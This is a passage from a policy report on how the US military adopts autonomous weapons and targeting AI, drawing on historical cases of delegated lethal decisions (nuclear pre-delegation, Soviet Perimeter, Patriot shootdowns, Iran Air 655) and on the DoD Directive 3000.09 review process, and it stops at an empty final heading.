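The most detailed recent account of this resistance is a study Steckler published in August 2026. He drew on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. He studied autonomous drones because they are among the hardest kinds of AI to adopt. He grouped what slows their adoption into eight barriers and judged which would survive a total war with a military equal such as China.

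| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | What he expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Waymo's driverless cars still need remote operators in difficult situations | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Resistance at first, until the consequences become plain |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed a drone and another its munition | Much faster procedures |
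| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industrial challenges | A manufacturer puts the cost of building drones in America at 100 times more, because of limits on Chinese parts | Higher output, but continuing shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in about 2013, but the Navy couldn't use it in operations until 2019 | Faster trials, down to some minimum of safety |
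| Integration | Army units had no good way to work a drone from a helicopter cockpit | Still difficult, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some steps speed up, but people still approve the use of force |

Steckler finds that total war would lower most of these barriers but not all of them. He notes that the United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and that Ukrainian leaders dropped their doubts about cheap drones once they saw what the drones could do. By contrast, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those wars drew plenty of public attention early on but didn't threaten America's existence.

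The study classifies the barriers but doesn't estimate how many months of delay each one causes, and Steckler says that they often overlap. The forecasts about total war are a well-informed officer's judgement, which is probably the most anyone can offer about a war that hasn't happened.

### Ten years of Apaches and Shadows

In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force called ODIN teamed drones with Apache attack helicopters. A. T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade involved, told Steckler that missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 percent when they worked together. Ball was describing his own brigade, but other officers were also impressed. The task force gave drones jobs that helicopters couldn't do, such as watching one place continuously or relaying radio messages over the horizon. It also kept changing its equipment as it learned.

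In 2014 the Army began putting Apache helicopters and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command. It needed a temporary replacement for the scout helicopters it was retiring, and it chose the Shadow because units already knew the drone and Apache pilots could take control of it from the cockpit. The Shadow was to scout ahead and mark targets for the Apache.

The pairing worked badly. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Apache crews were already busy, and using the drone meant looking away from their own sensors to deal with technical faults. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, recalled that aviation units saw the drone as "just a liability", although infantry units had valued it as a lookout.

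Some units stopped taking their Shadows to war. One company commander said that better reconnaissance aircraft were available where they were going. But the Army continued the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme.

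Steckler's account is more credible because he is criticizing something that won his own unit an award. But he spent years on the episode, so he may give it more weight than others would.

### Replicator

When the Replicator program began in 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers and promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the program had delivered hundreds, and most were Switchblade drones, which cost roughly a hundred times as much as most expendable drones used in Ukraine.

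Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the program's problems. Hicks had funded it from the services' existing budgets, hoping to move faster by avoiding "new bureaucracy". This let the services insist on their existing contracts, which were slower than the alternatives. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Nobody revised doctrine or organization, so units received the drones without guidance on how to use them. American industry was also too weak to build cheap drones in large numbers, and no change of procedure would have fixed that quickly.

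The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in 2025 and turned it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

Competition with China clearly influenced Replicator. It led to a public deadline, but the drones still had to pass through existing organizations, and the easiest way to meet the deadline was to buy a weapon the services already knew, the Switchblade, which turned out to be poorly prepared for jamming. The programme was therefore both slow and rushed. A person chooses the Switchblade's target, however, so Replicator isn't a case of premature delegation to AI.

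### Why failed methods survive

Steckler draws two conclusions about American military culture that seem to contradict each other. The services resist new methods, often by using new equipment to fight in the old way. But once they start a change, they stick to it whether or not it works.

Both habits make sense for an individual officer. Steckler describes a promotion system that rewards people who avoid failure, persist and report success. An officer takes a risk by proposing something unproven or by telling a superior that an official programme has failed. Company commanders in the Apache units had no good way to report their doubts, so they left the drones behind and said little.

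For AI that selects or proposes targets, sticking with a failed method is probably the more dangerous habit. Apache crews could do without the Shadow because their helicopters had their own sensors, and a Ukrainian soldier can stop using a bad drone because he has others and doesn't have to persuade anyone. A headquarters that has replaced most of its analysts with targeting software can't give up the software so easily. Errors in a target list are also much harder to see than the Shadow's failures, which the crews noticed because it was late or stuck on the ground.

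Steckler recommends anonymous channels through which soldiers could report failing systems. He also praises units that run their own experiments, including a 13-person lab in the 25th Infantry Division that builds and tests drones. These are modest proposals, but the Shadow programme might have ended years earlier if the Army had known what its units were doing.

### A command for autonomous warfare

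Hegseth has tried to overcome inertia by reorganizing. On September 30, 2026, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands normally direct forces that the Army, Navy and other services have recruited, trained and equipped. AutoWarCom would also have "service-like authorities" so that it could speed drones and robots into use across all the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress set a precedent in the 1980s when it created Special Operations Command, with its own budget and buying power, because it thought the services were neglecting special operations forces.

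The Pentagon wants the command to start work by October 1, 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare it. The team's leaders are Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has developed unmanned systems for special operations. The project is named after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated armoured French knights.

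Congress has not yet passed the law Hegseth needs to create a full combatant command. In April he told a House committee that he planned a sub-unified command, a smaller kind that a combatant commander can set up with the secretary's approval (DefenseScoop, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a full combatant command in its draft defence bill, with a four-star commander, special powers over testing and a limited power to buy drones. The committee's staff expected the command to eventually hand its forces over to the services. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the prospects of the draft's AI provisions as uncertain and the House's version as less extensive.

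The command's funding is also doubtful. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the start-up funds are to come from a separate budget bill that may not pass. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a November 30 memorandum in which West and Strasiser promised to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year and to name a commander by January 7. If Congress passes no law, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation might get a version of the command started, but the secretary can delegate only powers he already has, and his successor could take them back.

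The plan resembles what both Posen and Rosen describe. A civilian leader has intervened by picking two people from outside the usual chain of promotion. He is also creating new occupational specialties for "autonomous warfighters" in every service, and the memorandum set December 4 as the date for giving the services direction on them. It will take much longer to see whether these careers lead to promotion. According to Steckler, the Army's drone operators are enlisted soldiers with lower pay and lower educational requirements than helicopter pilots, and they still do the menial chores that go with their rank. A new job title would not by itself change their pay, educational requirements or chores.

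Resistance began before Hegseth's announcement. In June, the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA 2026) wrote to senators that a separate command would slow the development of unmanned systems. It argued that people who develop drones should work with those who develop other aircraft, and that a command built around one type of weapon makes little sense. David Deptula, a retired general at the association's research institute, added that drones under a separate command could be cut off from the commanders responsible for the outcome of a battle.

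An association that exists to support the Air Force and Space Force has an obvious interest in this outcome, but its argument rests on more than self-interest. The Shadow's history supports both sides. The Army put the drone under helicopter units, whose officers saw it mainly as an accessory, which is what advocates of a separate command fear. But as Deptula would expect, the Shadow had done well earlier, when it belonged to the infantry brigades that used it. Central authority doesn't guarantee speed. Steckler notes that a single office has run the F-35 fighter programme since 2001, and that the programme has had more than a decade of delays. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth says every service will set up its own component of the command, so he may end up with some of each arrangement.

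Rivalry is part of the background to this reorganization. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as increasingly aligned adversaries and complains that the military is slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields. Hegseth justified the command mainly by pointing to Ukraine's ability to adapt. The committee's complaint and Hegseth's argument are both reasons to learn faster rather than to match a particular enemy system.

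The command could nevertheless weaken safeguards. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) quotes West and Strasiser as saying that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". But they will judge their success by how fast they get units a solution to a battlefield problem in usable quantities. The Senate's draft would have the same organization buy systems, help put them into use and hold special powers over testing them. Such an organization has little incentive to look for faults that would delay a delivery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the Senate bill would also require a review process for autonomous weapons, which suggests that senators see some of this danger.

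### Whether slowness makes anyone safer

In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthis, the captain of a warship postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler treats this as an example of what happens when a navy introduces AI without doctrine or training. The decision was also sensible, since a crew under missile attack shouldn't have to learn how new software behaves. The captain's reluctance delayed a step that may have been premature.

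But delay makes a system safer only if somebody uses the time to test it. Tizard's committee spent several years on radar experiments before the Battle of Britain in 1940, so the RAF entered the battle with a system that had already been tested and corrected. By contrast, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests, and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. Marines in Vietnam received a new rifle, the M-16, that often failed. Delay can also be dangerous in its own right. Hundreds of American soldiers and marines died in Iraq and Afghanistan because vehicles that could withstand mines took years to arrive.

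Steckler doubts that a great war would immediately bring autonomous weapons. He argues that no commander will field equipment that puts their own troops at unacceptable risk, so armies would buy large numbers of cheap, remotely piloted drones, as Ukraine has. This is convincing for weapons that might harm the people who launch them, but less so for targeting software, whose mistakes mostly harm others.

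Steckler expects political and bureaucratic barriers to fall quickly in a total war, while shortages of batteries and chips persist. Those shortages would limit drones much more than targeting and planning software, so in a crisis the use of AI could grow faster than the number of officers able to check it.

Even in peacetime, inertia does least to slow the adoption of this kind of software, because a few headquarters can adopt it without retraining hundreds of units. Inertia therefore protects least where a wrong decision is hardest to notice. It also delays useful preparation, such as new doctrine and realistic exercises, along with the weapons.

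## Earlier cases of decisions handed over too soon

Armed forces handed decisions over in advance to subordinates and machines decades before they had what they would now call AI. American presidents gave generals permission to use nuclear weapons without asking, and armies let computers fire missiles at aircraft. Historians know how these arrangements turned out, but it is too early to know that about Maven or the V2U. For each case, it helps to ask what the rival threatened, how much time leaders thought they would have, which defects they knew about, which safeguard they gave up, and what happened next.

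### Permission to fire without the president

In the 1950s a Soviet attack on Washington could have killed the president before he gave an order. The United States responded with pre-delegation, giving commanders authority in advance to use a weapon if they could not reach their leaders. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), President Dwight Eisenhower asked for a policy in March 1956. By the end of that year he had allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Broader instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic followed in late 1959.

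Fear of the Soviet Union plainly led Eisenhower to authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The missile gap did not start the process, since he made his request before Khrushchev's boasts of 1957. But he did not rush the broader instructions. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows that he kept tightening the wording. In June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he asked the deputy defense secretary to meet them and make sure they understood the letter and the spirit.

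The documents contain other safeguards. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* reproduces a February 1957 draft that limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required an immediate report to the president. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required Strategic Air Command to authenticate the attack and find that it could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The parallel order in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to warn his aircrews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

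The instructions still left a large gap because they did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. Burr writes that if Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun those forces in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

Officials knew the danger. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said he worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide. Fourteen months later he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated but basically unchanged version of the instructions.

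No commander ever used the authority, but that is weak evidence that it was safe, because the situation it was written for never arose. Withholding it was dangerous too, since a state that can retaliate only on the order of one man in one city gives its enemy a reason to strike that city first. Eisenhower accepted the risk of delegating partly because he trusted the commanders. He could choose them and have someone question them in person about how they understood the order, which is not possible with software.

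### The Soviet dead hand

Soviet leaders had the same fear and relied more on machinery. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) pieces together an account of their system, Perimeter, from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff sends part of the launch codes to a radio bunker, which switches the system on. Electronic devices then check whether contact with the General Staff has been lost and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby. If both have happened, the system forms a launch order and transmits it to sites up to 600 miles away. Rockets there take off automatically and fly over the missile fields for 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to fire. The missiles below launch without any action by their crews.

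In a test on November 13, 1984, the Soviet Union launched a missile that transmitted a launch order to a second missile, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 launched in response, 40 minutes after the first missile. American intelligence saw both launches but thought the test unremarkable.

Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker did. Blair describes a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman, in an interview on Daily Kos (2009), described three or four duty officers who could launch after confirming that the system was on, that they had lost contact with their commanders, and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. Engadget's *Hitting the Books* also leaves the final decision with a junior officer. The accounts agree more on the first step. Blair says somebody senior has to turn the system on,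 and another journalist, Nicholas Thompson, said the same in an interview published by KPBS (2009).

The disagreement about the bunker may matter less than it seems, because an officer cut off from his superiors would have had little to go on except the readings the machine already had. His approval could easily have been a formality, though he could have refused.

Soviet engineers also designed a version that needed nobody in the bunker. Viktor Surikov, who led the work, described it in a 1993 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Seismic, light and radiation sensors would have launched the command rockets if the leadership were dead or out of contact. The director of Surikov's institute and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of a general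 he trusted, evidently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

The Soviet Union is the best case of a state keeping a decision with people despite intense rivalry. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that virtually all the Soviet officials interviewed had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Surikov added that knowledgeable Soviet leaders doubted their forces could absorb an attack and still respond effectively. These fears made the argument for automation about as strong as it could be, but General Andrian Danilevich recalled that the Soviets had found such systems "too dangerous and unreliable".

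Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger did enter service, for use only in crises. The interviews took place years after the events, and nobody has settled which account is right. Surikov's is somewhat more credible because a designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design.

If he was right, two circumstances probably made refusal easier. Perimeter already gave the Soviet Union most of the deterrent it wanted, so removing the last few officers from the decision would have gained it little. Officials from the design institute and the arms industry had approved the trigger, but the officers who rejected it belonged to the force that would have had to rely on it.

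Perimeter may even have made Soviet leaders less hasty in deciding whether to launch. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's reporting that its purpose was to restrain them, since they would feel less need to launch on a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts one such warning in 1979, when American computers reported a major Soviet attack, partly because somebody had loaded training data, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. False data of that kind could not have set off a system that waited for real explosions, but this does not show that Soviet leaders would in fact have waited.

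### Why ships and missile batteries have automatic modes

If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming anti-ship missile 25 km away, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, it arrives in 83 seconds. A gun that can hit it only in the last two kilometres has less than seven seconds, which leaves the crew no time to discuss what to do. Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that speed makes automation necessary for the immediate defence of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation list the main American examples, including the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system that controls a warship's missiles, and the Army's Patriot batteries.

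This is a sound reason to delegate. Few other things look like a missile heading for a ship at high speed, and the weapon fires only at what comes close. The reason is weaker when the same system also monitors airspace full of friendly or civilian aircraft.

### Patriot from 1984 to 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a first-hand account by an engineering psychologist who has worked on the Patriot missile system for the US Army since the late 1970s. Patriot needs an operator's authorization to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

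A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the company had adapted the rules for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an enemy warhead, and a mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft from both sides fly. Hawley's early studies found the rules too "brittle" for that airspace, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode.

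In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles gave Patriot crews too little time to manage each interception themselves, so they switched to automatic mode. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one. He thinks the Army came home complacent. In 1992 he warned the Army's system and training developers against relying on automatic mode, but "got nowhere".

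During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets. On March 22, a crew fired at what it thought was an Iraqi missile homing in on its radar, but the target was a British Tornado (Brookings, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*). Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. On April 2, another Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005, which names all three men).

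Before the second shootdown, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that a person could take another look before anything fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher that became ready fired. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

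The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly. Training exercises had repeatedly shown the same fault, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also called Patriot's operating method "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

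The scarcity of real targets explains much of what went wrong. Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which would look excellent in a trial. But Patriot had only nine missiles to engage, so the two mistakes made up 2 of its 11 engagements. It did engage all nine, and none caused any damage. Crews working by hand might have spared the jets but let a missile through.

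The Army could have taken a middle course by automating only the defence against ballistic missiles and leaving people to decide about anything that might be an aircraft. Patriot's design made that difficult, because automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. The false track shows that this would not have been a complete solution either, because the computer had classed the engagement that destroyed the F/A-18 as missile defence. After the second shootdown, commanders barred crews from putting launchers on fully automatic, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The Defense Science Board advised giving operators more control.

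Competition explains why Patriot had an automatic mode, which came out of preparations for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. But past success better explains why the Army relied on that mode in 2003, when the enemy was far weaker and had no comparable system. Michael Vane, the general who asked for a study of the shootdowns, was worried by what he called the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Psychologists have also studied excessive trust in automation in experiments.

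### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, not the ship's Aegis combat system, chose the target and decided to fire, although people often cite the case as an example of automation going wrong.

The captain of the USS Vincennes had about seven minutes from the airliner's take-off to decide whether to fire, and his ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, which had not defended itself, and 37 sailors had died. Crew members told the captain that the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

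Navy investigators concluded that the equipment had worked and that crew members under stress had misread it. *Machine Failing* disputes this division of blame, arguing that software can meet every technical requirement and still fail its users. It traces the accident to choices that officials and contractors made years earlier, with too little contact with the sailors who would use the system. For example, the ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a crew member had to work it out by comparing successive altitude readings on a smaller display, in a dark room during a gunfight.

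The Vincennes case is therefore a warning about decision-support systems, because 290 people died even though a person made the decision and had the right data available. It also suggests that human control would not necessarily have prevented the Patriot deaths. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with Aegis, attributes excessive trust in machines partly to each service's policies and procedures.

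### A rifle that jammed

The M-16 rifle is an example of haste, though it did not involve handing over a decision. The United States was fighting an enemy with good automatic rifles and wanted to give its own troops a lighter weapon quickly. The Army changed the powder in the cartridges without adequate testing and sent many of the rifles to Vietnam without cleaning kits. The rifles jammed in combat. Steckler blames the rush, and says the Army also issued untested body armour in the early 2000s.

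Soldiers died because of the M-16's faults, so haste can be deadly even when no decisions are handed over. But the men who suffered from the rifle's defects could also report them, as with Ukraine's cheap drones. A marine knew at once when his rifle jammed, and his officers and eventually his congressman heard about it. The Army changed the chamber, issued cleaning kits and taught soldiers to clean the rifle.

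Pre-delegation was nearly the reverse. Eisenhower transferred an enormous decision after years of drafting.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Threat and time to react | Known weakness | Safeguard dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-delegation, from 1956 | Soviet attack on Washington, with perhaps minutes to respond | A commander could misread an accident | The president's own decision | Nobody used it |
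| Perimeter, 1980s | American first strike, with minutes to respond | Risk of accidental launch in a crisis | Orders from the top, and control by missile crews | A test in 1984, no use |
| Soviet automatic trigger | The same | "Dangerous and unreliable" | None, if Akhromeev refused it | People stayed in the bunker |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Supposed Iranian fighter, about seven minutes | Not clearly known beforehand | None, since the captain decided | 290 dead |
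| Patriot, 2003 | Iraqi missiles, minutes at most | Brittle rules and poor recognition of friendly aircraft | The 1984 guidance against automatic mode | 3 dead |
| M-16, 1960s | Enemy rifles, but no split-second decision to automate | Ammunition nobody had tested properly | Testing | Jams and deaths, then repairs |

When leaders did hand a decision to a subordinate or a machine, they expected that the person who ought to make it would be too slow or already dead, and they were usually right. But the permission then spread to other situations and later administrations, which caused problems. Engineers wrote Safeguard's rules for a nuclear war, and the Army later used a version of them over Iraq. Eisenhower's instructions stayed in force after he left office, even under a defense secretary who thought they were a mistake. Granting this kind of authority in an emergency seems easier than taking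 it back afterwards, especially if nothing has yet gone wrong.

Insiders had also warned of the danger in the American cases where a decision was handed over. Their warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone warns against most military projects, including good ones.

None of these states delegated in order to match a rival's automation. Eisenhower would still have written his instructions if the Soviet Union had owned the same bombers and missiles but no computers, and Patriot crews would still have switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, however the Scuds were guided. Nor did fear of a rival lead any of these states to skip a test so that it could delegate sooner, which is the full claim about competition. The Army did skip tests in its hurry with the M-16, but soldiers still decided when to fire. The history supports the narrower claim that fear of a fast attack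 leads states to give up decisions.

### The refusals nobody wrote down

Writers study the Patriot deaths and Iran Air 655 because people died. A Phalanx gun that guards a ship for thirty years without hitting the wrong target prompts no inquiry, so nobody can estimate from these accidents how often automatic weapons fail.

Caution is even harder to find in the records. Akhromeev's refusal is known mainly because an American researcher interviewed the disappointed designer and kept his notes. Steckler's study includes the captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis in 2024 because a defence official happened to mention it. Steckler also describes THAAD, an American missile-defence system that began testing in 1995 and failed for years, which its manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. The Army did not get its first system until 2008. Because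 testing caught the effects of the rush, the records look like those of an ordinary late programme.

Secrecy also hides cases where states did hand over decisions. Pre-delegation became public only in the early 1980s, more than twenty years after Eisenhower approved it, and the text of the main instructions stayed classified until 2001. Some states may have delegated decisions to machines without outsiders knowing. The record therefore probably leaves out many refusals and some delegations, and it would be rash to guess which omission is larger.

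### Rules that engineers could read

Patriot's automatic mode followed rules that people had written. Engineers could read and debate them and predict some situations in which they would fail, as Hawley's team did before the first battery entered service. People could find the cause of even a hidden fault. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The computer's timing had drifted during long continuous use. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists already knew of the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

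Software that learns from examples has no such list of rules. Its designers can state what they want, such as "recognize howitzers", but not exactly which features of an image the software should use. They often can't tell which ones it uses, either. Steckler mentions US Marines who got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Repairs are also less predictable. When developers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more often.

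Learned software can use more of what the sensors pick up, so it may still make fewer mistakes than Patriot's rules did, but this is hard to prove. Scharre reports that in 2019 the research organization RAND found the Pentagon's test methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Steckler wrote in August 2026 that developers still struggle to design tests that predict how AI will perform in real conditions.

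Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because it argues that a system's design largely determines how well people can oversee it. The Patriot missile system's all-or-nothing mode supports this argument. But the Army began with the right guidance in 1984 and abandoned it after a successful war, and a check at the contract stage would not have prevented that.

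Patriot's record also gives an idea of how much testing would be enough. To be 95 percent confident that a system wrongly fires on fewer than 1 in 20,000 friendly aircraft, roughly Patriot's rate in Iraq, testers would need about 60,000 realistic trials without a mistake. If the system follows written rules, engineers can replace some of those trials by reading the code and checking what a change affects. An army that constantly retrains its recognition software, as Ukraine's has to, can't assume that test results from the old version still hold for the new one.

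## Testing and approval rules, and how they are changing

The United States has rules meant to catch faults like Patriot's before a weapon reaches the troops, although they exempt Patriot itself from the strictest part. They are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), and much of the public debate uses this directive's definitions of autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in January 2023. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has cut the office that checks the tests, and the president has ordered a rewrite of the directive. An arms-race theory would predict both steps, but the officials who took them often gave other reasons.

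### From a proposal to a fielded weapon

Suppose a company wants to sell the Army a drone that flies to one side of a village and attacks any howitzer it recognizes. The drone needs no special approval while it is a laboratory project or a field experiment. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind adoption-capacity theory, ran the Pentagon office in charge of the directive when the 2023 version came out. He told reporters then that the directive doesn't cover this early work, according to Breaking Defense.

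After that the drone needs two approvals from very senior people.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, test plans exist, and lawyers have done a first review |
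| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Tests covered realistic conditions, engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly, troops have training, someone will monitor the system in use, and lawyers have finished their review |

Between the two approvals, the Army has to test the drone under realistic conditions, which for a drone that hunts howitzers should mean jamming, decoys and tractors in view. Testers also have to look for behaviour that nobody designed. These testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons and to every way of buying a weapon, including fast-track contracts.

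Testing continues after the drone enters service. If engineers change the software, testers must confirm that the changes haven't degraded its safety features. If the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved, the drone has to go through both reviews again. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference. A drone whose recognition software gets new training data every few weeks could change a great deal without any single update looking substantial.

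The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the Arms Control Association notes has never been clearly defined. A defence official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, for its piece *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the text contains no such rule, and the senior reviews exist for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator's involvement.

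### The exemptions and the waiver

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. Systems that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. This second exemption covers the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis.

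The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. Networked air defences now qualify even if their supervisor is elsewhere. Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails, nobody on site can watch the weapon, which may still fire. Weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles also became exempt. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University noted that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon that wanders near enemy tanks. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but an attack on a tank can also kill the people inside.

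In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver covers the senior reviews but not the directive's chapter on testing, so under the directive the Army would still have to test its drone in an emergency. But Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can set aside any requirement that isn't in a statute, so it could probably waive any test that only the directive requires.

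### A review that few weapons seem to have faced

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The outlet suggested that either no program had combined enough autonomy with lethal force to require the review, or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation seems more likely, because the exemptions cover the automatic weapons the United States already had, and the most advanced new ones were still experimental.

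The Pentagon has since stopped answering questions about specific weapons. It told campaigners in January 2023 that it couldn't discuss them, and it gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer that September. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department still discloses little about how it applies the review process. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the department has ever rejected a weapon in review, or how long a review takes.

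No weapon had faced the review by 2019, so it can't have held one up by then. This weakens the complaint that the rules slow America down, although the review may have discouraged people from proposing weapons. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 version of the directive, officials didn't know whom to ask or where to start. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise them. Mary Wareham, of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, complained that the directive makes it easier to develop autonomous weapons, and Horowitz confirmed that it doesn't prohibit any.

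### Fewer people to check the tests

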